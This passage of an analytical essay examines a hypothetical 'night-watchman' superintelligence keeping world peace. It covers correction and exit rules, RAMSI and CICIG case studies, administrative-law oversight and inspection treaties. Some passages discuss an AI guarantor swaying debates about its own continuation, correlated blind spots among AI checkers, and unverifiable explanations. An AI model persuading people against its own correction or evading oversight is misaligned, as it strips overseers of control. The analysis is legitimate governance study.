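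A night-watchman AI wouldn't force any government to hand over a ministry. By ending large wars, it might even relieve some of the pressure on governments to do so. But many of today's civil wars might be too small for it to stop, and the countries fighting them would still be short of officials.

### Whether people could take the work back

A treaty could give every country the right to stop using the AI's courts or advisers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, argues that such a right means little unless there is a workable alternative, so that delegation "remains reversible in practice". An organisation may have legal authority over a system and physical access to it but still be unable to switch it off without disrupting services that people need.

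Suppose leaving the AI's court would be worth $2 billion a year to a country that dislikes its rulings. If the country still has working courts of its own, switching might cost $1 billion, which it would recover in six months. If it closed them long ago, rebuilding them might take ten years at $3 billion a year, and recovering that money would take another fifteen. The country has the same legal right to leave in both cases, but a government that faces an election in four years has little reason to start a project that takes twenty-five years to break even.

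According to the paper, independent backup systems, people who still have the necessary skills, and rehearsed procedures for switching over can make withdrawal less disruptive. A backup is useful only if it doesn't depend on the thing it replaces. A human court whose judges rely on the same AI to find precedents would have trouble functioning as soon as the AI was gone.

Even if a country were able to leave, an AI guarantor might influence its decision about whether to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed politics in writing without being told whether their partner was a human or a machine. The AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders. A guarantor that joined a debate about its own future could be the most persuasive participant, and Rost doubts that people could properly assess a superintelligence's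 reasons.

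## Whether the guarantee can be limited so that people keep governing

How an AI guarantor affects self-government depends partly on the rules it must follow, but rules that protect people from the guarantor can also make it less effective at keeping peace among them.

### The night watchman's safeguards

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes letting the major powers amend the night watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. This would make the ASI hard to capture but also hard to correct. Suppose there are five major powers that decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of supporting a change the world needs and a 30% chance of supporting a harmful one. The harmful change would pass about 0.2% of the time, but the needed change would pass only about 33% of the time.

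| Votes needed | Chance that a needed change passes | Chance that a harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 16% |

Founders who trusted their original rules would require five votes, while founders who expected to have made mistakes would require fewer.

Under Neyman's rule, the watchman continues when the powers disagree. Suppose it instead needed the votes of three of the five powers every ten years to continue. If each power had an 80% chance of supporting it, it would survive a vote 94% of the time, but only 16% of the time if each had a 30% chance. One satisfied power could no longer keep the others under the watchman, but everyone would know the date on which protection might end.

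Neyman also wants the amendment rules to avoid naming any country, because the United States and China may not matter much in a century. The United Nations Charter has this problem because it names the five permanent members of the Security Council and requires all five to ratify any amendment, so none can lose its seat against its will. Without names, though, the founders would need a formula for deciding which countries count as major powers. Military strength would be a poor measure after fifty years of enforced peace, and economic output might mostly reflect how much AI a country owned. Population is easier to count, but the United States would be unlikely to sign a treaty that gave India and China each about four times its weight.

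One of Neyman's suggestions for unclear cases is that the AI work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their power. That would settle most of these cases in favour of the strongest. A human panel could decide them instead, but governments might not obey it. One reader of the post noted that powerful governments have rarely deferred to impartial judges. China, for example, rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016. If the night watchman enforced the panel's rulings, governments could no longer ignore them, so they would fight much harder over who sat on the panel.

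Neyman also considers dividing the watchman into several systems. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision fell within the watchman's duties, and a third would carry it out. This helps only if the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks. If two systems each miss 10% of abuses and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of abuses will get past both. But two systems with similar training may miss the same 10%.

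Having machines check each other would not help people keep their skills. People could do the checking themselves when there was time. Russia massed troops near Ukraine for months before it invaded in 2022, which would have been long enough for a court to hear from both governments, but a nuclear missile can arrive in half an hour, which is too short for a hearing. Neyman also suggests dividing the work by subject, with one system guarding against biological threats, another against unsafe AI, and another negotiating between countries to prevent war. However, the negotiating system would do the work that diplomats most need to practise.

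If the United States and China couldn't agree on one watchman, each might build its own. The Chinese watchman would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. Neyman leaves open what would happen if the American watchman tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tried to stop the American one. With no authority above the two watchmen, the governments would have to keep negotiating, which would preserve human diplomacy but put Taiwan in danger. The American watchman would also oversee India, which would have none of its own. One reader preferred watchmen with separate territories, between which people could move freely. This would restore some of the outside pressure that Bostrom thought a bad singleton would escape.

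The mildest form of the guarantee would be an unarmed AI that kept the peace by diplomacy alone. It could not disarm anyone, so it would dominate people the least. If rivals trusted it with their secrets, it might prevent wars that begin because one side misjudges the other's strength. But it could not protect a side that had given up its weapons, and mediation made little difference in the civil wars Walter studied.

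### The exit dilemma

Neyman sees the night watchman as a transition, so it would eventually have to leave or shrink. Each obvious rule for deciding when this should happen gives someone a reason to behave badly.

If the guarantor leaves on a fixed date, its opponents can wait until then. Suppose a rebel faction could join the government now and receive a share of power worth 35. If it waits until the guarantor leaves, it expects to seize power worth 60, minus 3 for each year it has to keep its fighters together. The faction does better by waiting if the guarantor will leave within about eight years. A date twenty years away would remove this faction's reason to wait, but it would also let the finance minister put off training new staff.

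If the guarantor leaves once local institutions meet certain benchmarks, people who benefit from its presence have a reason to keep those benchmarks from being met. In 2008, the Peace Implementation Council set five objectives and two conditions for closing the High Representative's office in Bosnia. One objective was to settle who owned state property, so a party that wanted the office to stay could help keep it there by refusing to compromise on property. Donors can weaken this incentive by continuing their aid for some years after a country meets the benchmarks. They can also test what institutions can do, such as whether the police can handle an election alone, instead of requiring a political deal that any one party can block.

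A permanent guarantee avoids both problems but gives nobody a reason to prepare for its end. The better troop withdrawals combined approaches, with a rehearsal before troops left Liberia and a way for East Timor to call troops back. An AI could do both easily, since it could reduce its role one duty at a time and return within hours. But being able to call it back easily would make it less urgent for people to learn to manage without it.

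### Solomon Islands

The regional mission to Solomon Islands, known as RAMSI, tried to help the state without taking away its authority. *Revisiting RAMSI's 'Success Story'* (Ride, 2023) reports that a conflict there caused 200 documented deaths between 1998 and 2003. Militants forced the prime minister from office at gunpoint in 2000. His successors asked for help, and an Australian-led force of about 300 police and 1,800 soldiers from across the Pacific began to arrive in July 2003.

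The mission operated under a local law, the *Facilitation of International Assistance Act 2003*, which parliament passed unanimously. Australia considered a strong basis in local law essential to the mission's credibility, according to a government submission reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *Legal mandate*. The law required a review at least once a year, but when parliament voted for one in 2007, its supporters thought it long overdue, Solomon Times reported. Prime Minister Manasseh Sogavare, who proposed that review, was openly hostile to the mission, and his government threatened to repeal the law. Solomon Islanders could have ended the arrangement themselves, unlike Bosnians under the High Representative.

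The early results were impressive. *Australia's costly investment in Solomon Islands* (Hayward-Jones, 2014) reports that the mission collected some 3,700 surrendered or confiscated guns within three months. The economy grew by more than 80% over the decade. Police arrested former politicians, including Allan Kemakeza, the prime minister who had negotiated the mission's arrival. He was later jailed for crimes committed before 2003.

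But keeping legal authority did not prevent dependence. Australian and New Zealand officials took working posts in the finance ministry instead of only advising. They helped protect the budget from interference by members of parliament, but Hayward-Jones thinks this probably meant they did less to train local staff to work without them. Foreign aid rose from 22% of national income in 2001 to 61% in 2010. Police failed to contain riots in Honiara, the capital, in 2006. The mission then gave them better training, and they managed the 2010 election without incident, but they still relied heavily on its money and equipment.

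Before the mission began, Australian aid and defence officials had asked for firm criteria for leaving. Instead, the riots and then the 2008 financial crisis each became a reason to stay. Hayward-Jones calls this "mission drift" and blames politicians who would not make a difficult decision. Australia had spent A$2.6 billion on the mission by 2013. Haque and Porter, who had worked on Solomon Islands, challenged her view that the mission lasted too long, cost too much and achieved too little.

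When the mission closed in 2017, Australia signed a treaty that let Solomon Islands ask for help again. Sogavare, back in power, used it during riots in 2021, according to 9DASHLINE's *Solomon Islands stress*. The foreign forces helped restore order, but CSIS's *The Deep Roots of the Solomon Islands' Ongoing Political Crisis* notes that some people accused them of keeping him in power. An AI guarantor would raise the same problem if a prime minister could summon it without anyone else's approval. Requiring a vote in parliament might help, though a prime minister usually has a majority there.

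The mission had no mandate to change the country's politics. Politicians still win elections by handing out benefits, and governments still depend on shifting coalitions. Parliament removed Prime Minister Jeremiah Manele in May 2026, and by late August his successor, Matthew Wale, faced a no-confidence motion from one of his own ministers, according to Xinhua's *Solomon Islands PM faces no-confidence motion from cabinet colleague* (2026). The minister withdrew the motion, and Wale prevented another challenge by adjourning parliament indefinitely, according to BSS's *Solomons PM survives attempt to oust government* (2026). In November, Asia Pacific Report's *Solomon Islands government moves to end 'unstable coalitions, party defections'* (2026) reported that the government was trying to fix this instability itself. Solomon Islanders now remove prime ministers by vote rather than at gunpoint,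 but their police still needed foreign help as recently as 2021.

### Guatemala

Guatemala asked the UN for help with a narrower task. After a 36-year civil war ended in 1996, criminal networks with roots in military intelligence penetrated the government. In 2006 about 93% of murders went unsolved. The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) began work in 2007.

The commission had no courts or army of its own. According to *Containing Large-Scale Criminal Violence Through Internationalized Prosecution* (Trejo and Nieto-Matiz, 2023), it worked under Guatemalan law with local prosecutors and police, and together they broke up more than 70 criminal networks. Guatemalans therefore got practice in handling the hardest cases, which outsiders had largely taken over in some other missions.

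International Crisis Group's *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018) found that Guatemala's murder rate fell by an average of 5% a year after 2007, while rising 1% a year in similar countries. The share of murders that police solved rose from 7% in 2006 to 28% in 2013. The group estimated that the commission helped prevent more than 4,500 murders by 2017. Trejo and Nieto-Matiz put the figure at 20,000 to 30,000 by 2019. They used a synthetic control, which combines data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without the commission. The slightly longer period can't explain such a large gap, so the number of lives saved is very uncertain, though both studies found a substantial benefit.

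Guatemala renewed the commission's mandate four times. In 2017 the commission began investigating how President Jimmy Morales had paid for his campaign, and a year later he announced that he would not renew the mandate again. The commission closed in September 2019 with more than 60 corruption cases unfinished, according to Human Rights Watch's *Guatemala*.

Attorney General Consuelo Porras then stifled corruption cases and drove many justice officials into exile, according to ABC News' *Guatemala's new attorney general vows to dismantle predecessor's 'repressive' legacy* (2026). Her successor, Gabriel García Luna, says she dismissed between 800 and 1,000 employees. Porras denies the accusations against her. People still had the skills after the commission ended but lost their jobs for using them, so neither atrophy nor free-riding explains what happened.

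Porras also tried to stop Bernardo Arévalo from taking office after he won the 2023 presidential election. Months of protest helped Arévalo take office anyway, and García Luna replaced Porras in May 2026. García Luna has begun reopening cases, but España (2026) reports in *Cambió el MP con García Luna, pero no el tablero* that controversial judges from the Porras years remain in place. IBI Consultants saw a flaw in the commission from the start, because it relied on the institutions it was investigating to provide security, office space and trustworthy partners.

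Guatemala's experience suggests that governments should have less power to dismiss some guarantors than others. Letting a government send away foreign prosecutors respects its authority, but the leaders with the most to hide will be the first to do it. If a government could also dismiss a guarantor that protects people from genocide, the protection would be worthless. An AI guarantor might therefore need a few duties that no single government could suspend, and separate services, such as training judges, that any country could refuse. This would reduce domination but not end it, because carrying out those duties would still require a machine strong enough to disarm a state.

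### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures already delegate power to bodies that know more than they do. Aviation regulators, for example, understand aircraft better than the politicians who created their agencies or the judges who review their decisions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) uses American legal tools for controlling such agencies as a starting point for deciding what to delegate to AI.

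Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of great importance. An instruction to stop armies from crossing recognised borders would probably pass such a test, but one to prevent underhanded negotiation gives very little guidance. Caputo also suggests that people might keep some decisions largely for themselves, including how to design rules for autonomous military AI. The night watchman's main duty falls in that area.

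The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges had deferred too readily to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. The same reasoning counts against letting a night-watchman AI resolve doubts about its duties by simulating a panel. A human court could ask the AI for its interpretation without having to accept it.

Judges often can't tell whether an agency's technical decision is right, so they check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, and they reject explanations invented afterwards. Agencies must also publish many proposed rules and respond to public comments. A guarantor could do the same when drafting general rules, such as how many troops a country may station near a border, but in an emergency it would have to act before explaining its decision.

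A superintelligence could write a convincing explanation for almost anything, so requiring it to give true reasons is useful only if people can check those reasons against what happened inside the machine. Caputo thinks that tools for reading an AI's internal workings could eventually reveal more about an AI than courts can learn about human officials. Without such tools, a review might confirm only that the AI had followed the procedure. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and its examples concern matters such as safety testing at AI companies. Courts might also lack the power over a guarantor that they have over agencies, where officials who ignore a ruling can lose their jobs.

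### Leaving some disputes to people

Airlines have already had to decide how much work to keep for people when a machine does it well. In 2009 the autopilot on Air France flight 447 switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. Since 2019 its rules have required airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator.

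Governments living under a broad guarantor could similarly reserve some disputes for human judges and negotiators, even where the AI would do better. This can be illustrated with invented numbers and the version of the toy model in which new officials must learn from skilled ones. Suppose a society has 1,000 disputes a year and an AI would decide 2% of them badly. People would decide 20% badly with no capacity and 5% with full capacity, and the rate falls steadily as capacity rises.

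| Share of disputes left to people | Long-run capacity | Bad rulings a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| 20% | 0 | 56 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 73 |
| All | 0.75 | 88 |

Reserving a fifth of disputes for people is the worst choice here. It nearly triples the number of bad rulings, and people still lose their skills because the share is below the threshold needed to maintain them. Reserving half leads to only 17 more bad rulings a year than reserving a fifth, and it preserves a good deal of skill. If one bad ruling in a hundred led to a killing, reserving half would result in about one more killing every two years than leaving everything to the AI.

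Practice might not be justified even as a precaution against losing the AI. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of failing each year. After a failure, a society with no capacity would make 75 more bad rulings a year than one with a capacity of 0.50. Even if that gap lasted thirty years, each year of practice would prevent about 23 bad rulings on average, while causing about 53. Practice is worthwhile only if losing the AI would lead to something much worse, such as war, or if people value governing themselves for its own sake.

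A government could reduce the harm from letting people practise by choosing the cases carefully. Disputes over fishing quotas or trade are better practice than a border where troops are already shooting, and the losing party could have the right to appeal to the AI. Hospitals similarly let trainee surgeons operate on real patients while a senior surgeon stands ready to take over. But people who know the AI will rescue them may take less care, as the Polish doctors may have done. Exercises are the only acceptable practice for war, since nobody could justify allowing a real invasion to keep generals competent.

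### Agreements without an enforcer

States could also try to keep the peace without a higher authority by inspecting each other. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests conventional treaties if AI improves fairly steadily but people do not fully trust it. The major powers would build stronger systems gradually and let each other verify the training.

Inspections can prevent some wars without any outside punishment. In Fearon's first-strike problem, state A won 70% of the time if it attacked and 40% if it waited, so no division of territory worth 100 was safe. Suppose inspectors make surprise attacks much harder, so that A wins 60% of the time if it attacks and 50% if it waits. After subtracting the 10 that each side loses by fighting, A can expect 50 from attacking first and B can expect 40. Any division that gives A between 50 and 60 is now better for both than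 attacking.

Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes under military rule. In 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and neither country has built a bomb. But they were already on good terms by then, so the inspections may have strengthened their trust more than created it.

Verification is less useful when a government no longer wants the agreement. The Open Skies Treaty let more than thirty countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. By then satellite images had made the Russian troop buildup public, but this did not stop the invasion.

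Other countries also need time to respond to what they find. Suppose inspectors take three months to discover a secret AI project, and other countries need another nine to catch up or cut off its supply of chips. With a total delay of one year, they could deter a project that would take three years to gain a decisive advantage, but not one that would take six months. Faster AI progress therefore makes it harder to manage without an enforcer.

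One reader of Neyman's post doubted that an AI would add much, because states could already threaten terrible punishment for breaking a promise. The reader thought states don't do this because they haven't decided what they want to promise. That may explain some failures, but a threat of nuclear war over a minor violation is also hard to believe, since carrying it out would be disastrous for the country that made it.

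Treaties without an enforcer would keep inspectors, diplomats and military planners at work, and no single machine could overrule everyone. But these treaties would also leave people exposed to wars that a guarantor could have stopped. They would offer the least protection to people threatened by their own government, since the treaty partners might have little reason to intervene.
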